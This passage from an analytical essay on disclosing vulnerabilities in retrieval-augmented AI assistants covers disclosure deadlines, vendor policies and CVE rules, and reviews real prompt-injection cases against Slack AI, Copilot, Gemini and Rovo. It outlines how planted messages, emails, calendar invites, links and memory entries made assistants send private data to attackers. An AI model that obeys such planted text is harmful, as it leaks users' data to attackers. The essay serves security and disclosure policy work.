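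Still, the PHP case supports withholding more than the leak suggests. The embargo lasted about ten weeks from Calif's discovery, long enough for the maintainers to finish a fix they had not managed in two years. When the details got out, most attackers couldn't turn them into a reliable attack, partly because they had to know exactly which version and build of PHP a server was running. The security firm Trail of Bits had written an exploit that its chief executive said worked against ordinary servers, but kept it private. Publishing it that week could have led to many more break-ins. Rapid patching and the difficulty of the attack also helped limit break-ins, and nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

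### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew on the PHP response to propose a process for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. Help Net Security sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that protect many others get early notice. A hosting company might test a mitigation, for example, while a security company writes filters to block the attack.
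3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Whether an organisation is told early depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which may be a few signs of attack to look for in network logs or a working exploit.

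This is almost the opposite of Project Zero's practice of telling only the vendor, partly to avoid leaks, and the PHP leak is consistent with that worry. But hosting companies need time to prepare, and a vendor cannot patch their servers for them. OpenAI has not settled the question and is asking maintainers and operators how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak and how long the embargo should last. It says responders should reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks or attackers start using it.

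The proposal assumes that there are maintainers to put in charge and a patch for everyone to prepare for, as there are with a flaw in PHP. There may be neither for an attack that works on thousands of separately built retrieval assistants. The second stage would still be useful, because a few search companies and makers of retrieval software protect a great many users.

### The deadlines of November 2026

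On 13 November Project Zero announced that it would shorten its disclosure deadlines. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* describes the new policy, "Full X", under which the team publishes a bug's details X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

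The team also dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days that followed a patch. In Project Zero's old example, a vendor released its patch on day 47 and the details came out on day 77. Under Full 90 the details would come out on day 90, so a fast vendor at first gets more time than before. Under Full 60 they would come out 13 days after the patch, and under Full 30, 17 days before it.

Project Zero's first reason is that a bug is now more likely to be rediscovered and reach attackers during the embargo, which makes a long embargo less useful. Its second is that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that the team now treats the step as roughly instant. Waiting another month to publish the details then protects nobody and may give users a false sense of secrecy. The third reason is that the team finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and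 it no longer has time to argue with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

Three days later Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other organisations' software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the limit from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic may allow longer if a repair is exceptionally complex. The policy does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products, so a researcher who finds an injection attack on Claude can't use it to hold the company to 30 days.

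Anthropic and Google cite much the same trend but disagree about what to do after a patch. Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, down from 45, so that users have time to install the fix. That wait helps only against attackers who could follow a write-up but could not work out the flaw from the patch, and Google's Project Zero evidently thinks AI has left few such attackers.

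They also treat severity differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but it doesn't settle which deadline is best, because a severe flaw does more harm whether attackers find it during a long embargo or the researcher publishes it before a patch exists.

One clause in Anthropic's policy suits attacks on retrieval systems better than anything in Full X. When a flaw reflects a pattern that affects many projects, the company aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public, but the policy includes no method for finding them all.

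### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadlines would reveal unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster, so the team is introducing the shorter deadlines in stages. Vendors also warned that they would have to fix bugs reported by Google before more serious ones reported by others, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

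ITPro reports that the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted maintainers would "burn out and give up". It also carries a reply from Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, who said volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. Those were carefully written reports from a team that maintainers have every reason to take seriously, so the record doesn't show that maintainers could handle everyone else's reports as quickly. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025.

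The PHP flaws are an example of what the objectors fear. A strict 30-day deadline, counted from Calif's discovery on 11 August, would have put the details online on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch. Google did not find those flaws, and a deadline might have made the maintainers hurry. But they were already working with OpenAI and several security firms, so it is hard to believe they could have finished in less than half the time.

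Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thinks that vendors have a fair point but that attackers would otherwise set the deadline. This is the best argument for the change, and it depends on the rediscovery rate. If attackers will probably find a flaw within a month, a 90-day embargo mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Publishing after 30 days without a patch creates a new danger if attackers would probably have taken a year. Google and Anthropic, which have seen far more reports than anyone outside, both believe that rediscovery within a month is becoming normal. Outsiders could judge that claim more easily if the companies published the rate.

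### Planted text outside the laboratory

For ordinary software, then, secrecy now delays attackers by a few weeks, and sometimes only hours. It is even less effective against planting text for a language system to read, because that takes less technical skill than the PHP attacks. Most people who had the details of the PHP flaws couldn't turn them into a reliable attack. Planting a page only requires writing, and the marketing service that Liu and colleagues hired used methods anyone could think of without a research paper.

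It is much harder to tell whether people who plant text have learned from published research. OffSeq could recognise attacks on PHP by the form of the request, and in one case by the name of the tool. A false help page has no such mark, and may look the same whether its writer used PoisonedRAG's method, copied a competitor or guessed well. A company that finds such a page usually cannot find out which of these happened.

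Published methods like PoisonedRAG's should matter most where simply posting content fails. The evidence from software suggests that attackers with AI tools could work out some of those methods themselves. To do so, they need to be able to tell whether an attempt has worked. With a public AI search engine, anyone can plant a page, ask the question and revise the page until the answer changes. An outsider cannot do this with a company's internal assistant. Methods for attacking internal assistants therefore probably stay secret longer, and the most likely attacker there is an employee who can both edit the files and question the assistant.

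## Who can fix an attack on a retrieval system, and who should be told?

Private disclosure works only if the researcher can find the right people to tell. Suppose a company builds an assistant from a retriever that anyone can download, a commercial language model accessed over the internet, a database product that stores the passages and their embeddings, and its own internal wiki. The company's developers wrote the application that connects them. A researcher finds that anyone who can edit the wiki can plant a page with a false help-desk number, worded so that the retriever ranks it above the genuine page. The retriever's developer, the model provider, the database vendor and the company all contributed to the wrong answer, but none of them made an obvious mistake.

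### What each owner could change

The group that published the retriever, perhaps at a university or in a company's research lab, could train a version that is harder to fool and put a warning on the download page. It can't change the copies people have already downloaded, and it usually doesn't know who has them. A company that hears about the new version has to recompute the embedding of every passage in its store before switching, because two retrievers' embeddings aren't comparable. A report to the group would therefore reach only some of the people at risk, and slowly.

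The developer of the language model can change it for all customers at once, as OpenAI did after the data-extraction attack. It could train the model to ignore commands in retrieved text, which would help against indirect prompt injection. This training would help much less against the false help-desk number, because the planted page contains no command. The developer could also teach the model to point out disagreements between passages, but that works only when the retriever has also fetched the genuine page. It could email its customers, though it may not know which of them have built retrieval assistants.

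The database maker could record who added each passage, let customers restrict retrieval to approved authors, and turn that restriction on by default. It has a customer list, so it could send an advisory to many of the companies that need one. Each customer would still have to install the update and decide which authors to trust, and companies that use another database wouldn't get the advisory.

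The company owns the wiki's pages and controls who can edit them. It can delete the false page in a minute, let only the IT department edit help pages, and change its application to use only those pages when answering questions about passwords. None of the other owners can do as much for the company's employees. But a report to this company does not protect employees at the thousands of other companies with similar assistants.

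### A flaw in one product or a weakness in the design

Suppose that a database doesn't apply its permission settings when a retriever queries it, so any employee can use the assistant to find out about a colleague's sick leave. The database maker wrote the faulty code and can patch it. The flaw affects every customer with that version of the database, but not customers of other databases. Coordinated disclosure was designed for flaws like this one, so the researcher should tell the database maker and wait before publishing.

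The planted page is different because the company could replace the retriever, the model and the database with competitors' products and still have the problem. The researcher should first tell the company, which can act the same day. The makers of widely used models and retrieval software should also get the details, since they may make the attack harder for many customers at once. Everyone else who runs such an assistant can learn of the problem only from a public warning. Because no single vendor can write a patch, there is little reason to delay that warning to wait for one.

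In July 2022, experts from industry, government and universities discussed such problems at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explain why weaknesses in AI are harder to patch than ordinary bugs. Retraining is expensive, and removing a weakness can make the model worse at its normal work or may not be possible at all. Many organisations also adapt a shared model to their own needs or update it constantly, so an attack or defence that works on one version may not work on another. People also disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be trying to defeat it or may be wearing them because of the sun.

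The workshop participants nevertheless thought that coordinated disclosure and the CVE catalogue were broad enough for many AI weaknesses, and saw no need for separate processes. They were clearly right about the database flaw, but the difficulty with the planted page is passing the report on. Musser and colleagues found that organisations rarely shared what they knew about AI vulnerabilities with their peers, their users or other companies in the supply chain. Several participants wanted regular exchanges but had no network for them. Many also opposed telling the public about every vulnerability. That makes sense while a vendor is preparing a patch, but it would leave the operators of retrieval assistants with no way to find out.

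Sending reports to the right place is still difficult, even for ordinary software. At a July forum run by the CVE Program (2026), Daniel Larson of CISA described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components that other software depends on, where nobody was clearly responsible for cataloguing the flaws. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described the opposite problem of identifying which finished products contain a component with a known flaw. A retrieval assistant has both problems, and its operator may never have published a list of its parts.

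### What 264 AI vendors accept

A researcher who has chosen a vendor to notify still needs that vendor to accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from nine product categories listed by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web, and collected 168 policies. They analysed in detail the 48 that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

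Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find, not even an email address for security problems. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. AI vulnerabilities were mentioned by 18%. Developers of generative models did better: 48% mentioned AI and 8% lacked a channel. Makers of data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot. That is less reassuring when the platform feeds a retrieval assistant, because an attacker can reach it through a document.

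Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- The 46 "proactive" vendors address AI reports in their policies. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain how they will judge them. Another 29 simply add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
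- The 115 "silent" vendors accept security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- The 103 "restrictive" vendors either have no channel or refuse AI reports.

The last label is a little unfair, since 96 of those 103 vendors have no channel for any kind of report and only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to the forms that researchers fill in, so a vendor may receive AI reports without having decided whether it wants them.

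The policies that did mention particular problems treated them very differently:

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors seem fairly open to reports of prompt injection, which is in scope in 71% of mentions, but there are only 14 mentions among the 264 vendors. The figure for data poisoning may not apply to the planted page, because the term usually means tampering with the data that a model learns from, while the planted page changes only what the model reads when somebody asks a question. A vendor could reasonably accept reports of data poisoning and reject reports of planted pages, or the reverse.

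The table also suggests that a vendor's decision to accept a report depends heavily on how the researcher describes the attack. Vendors nearly always accept problems that they define by the security goal an attacker breaks, such as keeping one customer's data from another. If a planted document makes the assistant send out private files, the researcher can report unauthorised access to data, and the method hardly matters. The false help-desk number is harder to report, because someone sorting reports in a hurry could easily file the assistant's wrong answer under hallucination, which only one policy accepted.

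Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling AI applications help reports reach the right owner by either forwarding relevant ones to the developer of the underlying model or stating which AI services they use and where to report problems with them. Microsoft has gone further and extended its bounty to all its products and to third-party code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Forwarding a report to the model's developer would work well for an injected command that the developer can train the model to ignore, but for the help-desk page it would mostly move the report away from the people who control the documents.

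### Vendors' reasons for refusing reports

Seven vendors in the study excluded some AI problems as expected behaviour. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That distinction is sensible, and it supports accepting reports about planted documents, because the person who writes the page and the employee who rings the false number are different people. The attack isn't expected behaviour either, since the company expects its assistant to answer from the wiki but doesn't expect anyone with an editing account to be able to give instructions in the IT department's name.

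Another eight vendors wanted evidence of harm. This requirement spares them from reading many reports of rude chatbots, but it is hard for makers of components to apply. The retriever's maintainers can't tell whether a company uses it for lunch menus or for password resets, so they can't judge how much harm a misleading result would do. A researcher can partly solve this by showing the whole attack on a test copy of an assistant, from the planted page to the wrong answer.

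Five vendors excluded problems that they could not reproduce consistently. Reproducibility helps show whether a report is genuine, but it is a poor measure of the damage an attack can do. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a vendor may well try a reported attack once and see it fail. The researcher can report a success rate, and even a low rate can be serious. If the false page appears in one answer in ten and 300 employees ask for the help desk's number in a year, about 30 of them will get the attacker's number.

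Two vendors refused reports because they could not patch the problem. OpenAI argued at the time that security problems in models are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a particular jailbreak, and that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. They can both be right, because a vendor can patch one exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. A vendor can reasonably decline to pay for the hundredth example of a known weakness, but refusing to read the report is much harder to defend, since the vendor might at least find a mitigation or warn its customers.

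These refusals also weaken the case for an embargo, which is reflected in Project Zero's rule of publishing at once when a vendor refuses to patch. But the researcher still has to consider the vendor's customers, who may be in danger whatever the vendor calls the problem.

### Bounties and safe harbours since the study

OpenAI changed its position in March 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers attacks in which an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

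A hidden command in a web page that makes ChatGPT's agent send off a user's files would clearly qualify. The false help-desk page probably wouldn't, even if the company's assistant ran on an OpenAI model. The company built the assistant, so it is not an OpenAI product, and the employee rather than the agent gives away the password. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The company would have to take most of those steps for the false help-desk page.

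In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, on adapting vulnerability disclosure to safeguards, the protections that stop people misusing a model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies broadly welcomed public disclosure programmes but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. They advised developers to deal with the weaknesses they know about before inviting outsiders, define the scope clearly, and give each report an identifier so that others can track and reproduce it.

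The agencies raised but did not answer the two questions that matter most for retrieval systems: how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several models, and how to judge a weakness's severity without knowing where people have deployed the model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, likewise treats jailbreaks that work on every query as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug.

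Researchers also need to know that nobody will sue them for testing. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly concerns unauthorised access, which many attacks on AI don't require. But Musser and colleagues point out that it also forbids causing damage without authorisation, and defines damage to include any impairment of the integrity of data. So a researcher who plants a test page in a company's live wiki without permission has some reason to worry. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent civil lawsuits, and it isn't clear that every test of a model's behaviour counts as security research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered outside evaluators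 comprehensive protection.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that January. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else takes action. It covers tests of how a model behaves, including attempts to get past its safeguards. According to HackerOne's documentation, new programmes get the older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default but have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which products or problems a programme accepts.

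The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, which is a serious limit for an assistant with four owners. The company could authorise tests of its wiki and application, but it could not waive the model developer's terms of service. GitHub's policy allows it to share the substance of a report with an affected third party, but only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It won't share the researcher's name without written permission. If more vendors followed these rules, a researcher could safely report a problem to one owner and let that owner inform the others.

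Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a policy of automatically publishing reports of flaws at least 30 days after the fix. The policy covers reports that Google receives from 1 December 2026 onwards and rewards with $10,000 or more. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits. People building similar products will be able to learn from serious flaws in Google's without depending on each researcher to find time to write a paper. But publication requires both a large reward and a fix, and a weakness in the general design of retrieval systems may get neither, so the policy will mostly inform outsiders about flaws that Google could repair.

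### When an AI weakness gets a CVE

Many companies decide what to update by checking CVE records against a list of the software they run, so they can easily miss an attack that has no CVE identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, govern the organisations that assign the identifiers. The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of a product weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each record must name at least one product that is or might be affected.

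AI products can qualify. The rules forbid an assigning organisation from deciding solely on the basis that a product uses AI, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, displays a prompt-injection record for the code-hosting product GitLab that lists the exact affected versions. Applied to the company's assistant, the rules give different results for different problems:

- The database that ignores its permission settings would get a CVE.
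- A database that let anyone add documents unless the customer changed a setting would probably get one too, because insecure default settings should usually count as vulnerabilities.
- Code in the retriever that let a malicious file take over the server would also qualify. If the maintainers had no assigning organisation of their own, MITRE, which runs the catalogue, could assign the identifier.
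- A bug in the application that the company wrote for its own staff would normally not qualify, because the application was never publicly available.
- A planted page that gets past a filter would normally not qualify either. The rules generally exclude ways around detection methods that everyone knows are imperfect, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the filter itself contains a specific flaw.

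The CVE Program has rules for problems that affect many products, but they don't fit a general attack technique well. Products that contain the same faulty code share one identifier. If products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions or specification, each gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use those functions or that specification, in which case one identifier covers them all.

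Retrieval-augmented generation is a design with no maker and no common specification. Even if an assigning organisation interpreted the rule broadly enough to include it, somebody would have to decide whether a retrieval assistant can be built securely. When that is uncertain, the rules recommend a separate identifier for each product known to be vulnerable. This could produce many nearly identical records, none of which would cover the assistants companies built for themselves.

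General weaknesses belong in the CWE list. Its entry for prompt injection, which CIRCL displays, lists retrieval-augmented generation as a route for untrusted text, with a caution that indirect prompt injection may need a different entry. Developers can use such an entry to avoid a mistake, but customers can't use it to find out whether a particular assistant has the problem or when somebody has fixed it.

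NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models themselves should almost never get CVEs. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security goal, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. For most attacks it answers no to both, because they exploit normal behaviour common to all models. The one exception it considers is a model trained on deliberately poisoned data, since users could identify and stop using that model file. The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance and thought that most problems arise in applications rather than models.

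NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the application that passed the commands on is at fault. The comparison is weakest on prevention, which matters most for retrieval. A web developer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model reads both as one text. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way SQL injection attacks can be", as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports. The NCSC calls it a residual risk that no product can fully remove and organisations have to manage through careful design and operation. NVIDIA is probably right that a CVE for every model would add little. But under its argument, the problem falls to application builders,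 who can reduce it but not eliminate it.

AI companies already take part in the CVE system, though mostly for reasons other than attacks on retrieval systems. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for flaws in its own products, but not for jailbreaks or hallucinations, and generally not for problems on its own servers, so it could fix an injection attack on ChatGPT without a CVE record appearing. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability coordination, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Cerkovnik was talking mainly about the many bugs that AI tools now find in ordinary software.

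The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* has the same purpose. For an initial six months, it would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. Participants must notify the supplier before publishing anything and identify the product by its code repository or download page. The company's assistant has no repository or download page, and the supplier to notify about the planted page would be the company itself.

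## What happened when attacks on deployed retrieval products were reported

Many organisations buy their assistant as a finished online service instead of building one. One vendor runs the whole product on its own servers, so a researcher knows whom to tell, and the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Coordinated disclosure should therefore work better for these products than for any other retrieval system. Since 2024, security firms have reported and published a series of attacks on them, and the vendors' responses have ranged from a patch within a week to more than two months of near silence.

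### Slack AI

Slack is a workplace messaging service with private channels and public ones, which anyone in the organisation can search. Its assistant, Slack AI, answers questions using messages from both. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes it as a RAG-style search tool. The security firm PromptArmor found that anyone with an account could plant instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined. If a colleague then asked Slack AI for a secret key kept in a private channel, the assistant displayed a link that sent the key to the attacker when clicked.

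According to the timeline in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the firm reported the attack to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said that it intended to publish. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which every member can search, and called this "intended behavior". PromptArmor published the attack on 20 August, including the exact text of the planted message. Slack (2024) announced on 21 August that it had deployed a patch the day before and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

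Slack's reply that members can read public channels was correct but missed the point of the report, which claimed that text in a public channel could make the assistant reveal information from a private one. Slack's staff may have seen the planted message in the video and mistaken it for the stolen data. PromptArmor praised them for answering quickly and blamed the misunderstanding on how new prompt injection was. A clearer video or one more exchange of messages might have resolved it.

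Slack had already received the evidence privately when PromptArmor published on 20 August, so publication mainly let customers, journalists and attackers read about the attack too. Slack went from rejecting the report to deploying a patch in about a day. This fits Schneier's account of vendors that act only once a flaw is public.

The order of events doesn't prove that publication caused the patch, because some of Slack's engineers may have kept investigating after the 19th. Slack mentioned a researcher's blog post of 20 August but did not name PromptArmor in its notice, and SC Media could not get direct confirmation that Slack and PromptArmor had described the same issue. If publicity was the cause, a post without the planted text might have worked as well. PromptArmor waited only a day after the refusal, so nobody knows how Slack would have responded to another week of private argument.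 Slack never explained what it had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed the weakness or only blocked the published version of the attack.

PromptArmor said it published so soon because customers needed to protect themselves. On the day of the report, Slack had extended the assistant to uploaded files, which might let an attacker without a Slack account plant instructions in a document. Administrators could switch off the file feature, but that did not stop the attack PromptArmor had demonstrated, which used messages. PromptArmor had not tested the attack through files. Until the patch arrived, customers had little defence against a working attack that anyone could copy. Slack deployed the patch the same day.

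### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. The start-up Aim Security found that an attacker could email the employee hidden instructions along with passages on common office subjects, which made Copilot's retriever likely to select the email. When the employee later asked a routine question, Copilot could send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

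Aim called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft took the report seriously from the start, but its first attempted fix, in April, was not enough. In May the company found further security problems around the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the finished patch to May. Aim published on 11 June. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, and said that no customers had been affected.

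Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a repair. He blamed this partly on the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Slack may therefore have had the same difficulty as Microsoft, even though Microsoft welcomed the report it received and Slack rejected its own.

Aim waited for the complete fix and hoped that publication would then make other vendors "wake up". A 90-day deadline would have expired by about the end of April, before Microsoft had found the remaining problems, so waiting protected Copilot's customers but not those of other assistants. Gruss thought the same weakness could affect products such as Salesforce's Agentforce, whose users heard nothing until June. An announcement without technical details, like those Project Zero began making that July, could have warned them sooner.

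### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo published an attack on Google's assistant Gemini, which can read a user's calendar. An attacker sent the user a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about the day's schedule, it copied details of private meetings into a new calendar event that the attacker could often read.

Google confirmed and fixed a flaw that let attackers use a calendar invitation to steal calendar data through Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Google had added defences against malicious invitations after the firm SafeBreach reported such an attack in August 2025, but a version from another firm, Miggo Security, got past them, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026).

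### Three more attacks on Copilot

The security firm Varonis published three attacks on Copilot in 2026, each beginning with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. In *Reprompt* (2026), the link carried a command for Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One click ran the command in the victim's account, and Copilot sent personal information to the attacker. Varonis had reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis said at the time that the enterprise version was not affected.

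Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar link that worked against enterprise search. One click made Copilot search the victim's email, calendar and files and put what it found into the address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the stolen text to the attacker. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and said it had no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis published the full method on 15 June, after the fix.

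In SearchLeak, the link contains the command, so the attacker doesn't need to plant a document. But retrieval makes the attack much more damaging, because the assistant can find and collect anything in the company's files that the victim is allowed to read.

Microsoft took longest to fix the third attack, which Varonis reported in December 2025. It released patches on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that one click on a link could make Copilot Personal send out email from a connected account. A malicious web page could also plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

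By the time Microsoft patched Reprompt, it already had a report of CoSnitch, another attack that started from a link. Varonis published Reprompt and SearchLeak while CoSnitch was still unpatched, and attackers could learn from both write-ups that links into Copilot were worth examining. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, but publishing a fixed flaw can draw attention to similar flaws that the vendor has not fixed.

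### Two reports about Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian sells Jira, which tracks tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which stores internal documents. Its assistant Rovo searches both. PromptArmor found that an attacker could hide instructions in a file that a user might download and give to Rovo. When the user asked for help organising tickets, Rovo sent the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's website.

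According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the firm reported the attack on 23 May 2026 and received thanks and a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July but heard nothing more. On 5 August, 74 days after the report, it published the attack and said that Rovo was still vulnerable.

Varonis had meanwhile found another attack on Rovo and reported it through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that carried the attacker's command, much as in the attacks on Copilot. One click on the link made Rovo search the victim's data and send the results out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July, paid $6,000 and had Varonis check the fix.

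Atlassian could therefore handle a report about Rovo well. The link flaw may have been easier to fix, because Atlassian could change how Rovo treated one kind of link, whereas Rovo has to read files to do its job. Bugcrowd may also have helped by giving the report a priority and a visible status. Neither finder said whether the July repair affected the attack through files. If PromptArmor tested the attack again before publishing, the repair hadn't affected it. The Hacker News had found no sign of a fix by 8 August, but three days is too short to conclude that publicity failed.

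PromptArmor had a better reason to publish the Rovo attack than the Slack one, because customers could do something about it. Administrators could block Rovo for particular apps and, on some plans, for particular groups of users. They also needed to know that switching off Rovo's web search did not stop the attack, because Rovo could still open web addresses.

### The cases side by side

| Attack | Reported | First known answer | Fixed | CVE | Published | Known exploitation |
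|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | 14 Aug 2024 | Questions, then "intended behavior" | 20 Aug 2024 | None announced | 20 Aug 2024, with the planted text | None |
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Jan 2025 | Welcomed the report | May 2025, after a failed fix in April | CVE-2025-32711 | 11 June 2025, full method | None |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Aug 2025 | Not public | Jan 2026 | None announced | Jan 2026, full method | Not stated |
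| Gemini calendar | Not public | Confirmed the flaw | Before publication | None announced | Jan 2026, method explained | Not stated |
| SearchLeak (Copilot) | Not public | Not public | By 15 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | 15 June 2026, full method | None |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Dec 2025 | Not public | 18 Aug 2026 | None announced | Aug 2026, full method | None |
| RovoBlast (Rovo) | Not public | Not public; later paid a bounty | 8 July 2026 | None | Aug 2026, method explained | None reported |
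| Rovo, through a file | 23 May 2026 | Thanks and a case number | Not confirmed by 8 Aug 2026 | None | 5 Aug 2026, unfixed, step by step | None reported |

The fastest fix came on the day of publication and the slowest after eight months of private cooperation, but this doesn't mean that publicity produces better repairs. Slack may have changed only one filter, while Microsoft had to address three connected weaknesses in CoSnitch. Because report dates are missing, any average time to fix would be meaningless.

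Only Microsoft assigned CVE identifiers, including one for a further set of Copilot flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported in 2025 and later described in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. None of these fixes required customers to install anything, and Microsoft published its EchoLeak notice purely for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The notices are still useful because a company deciding how far to trust Copilot can look up some of its past flaws.

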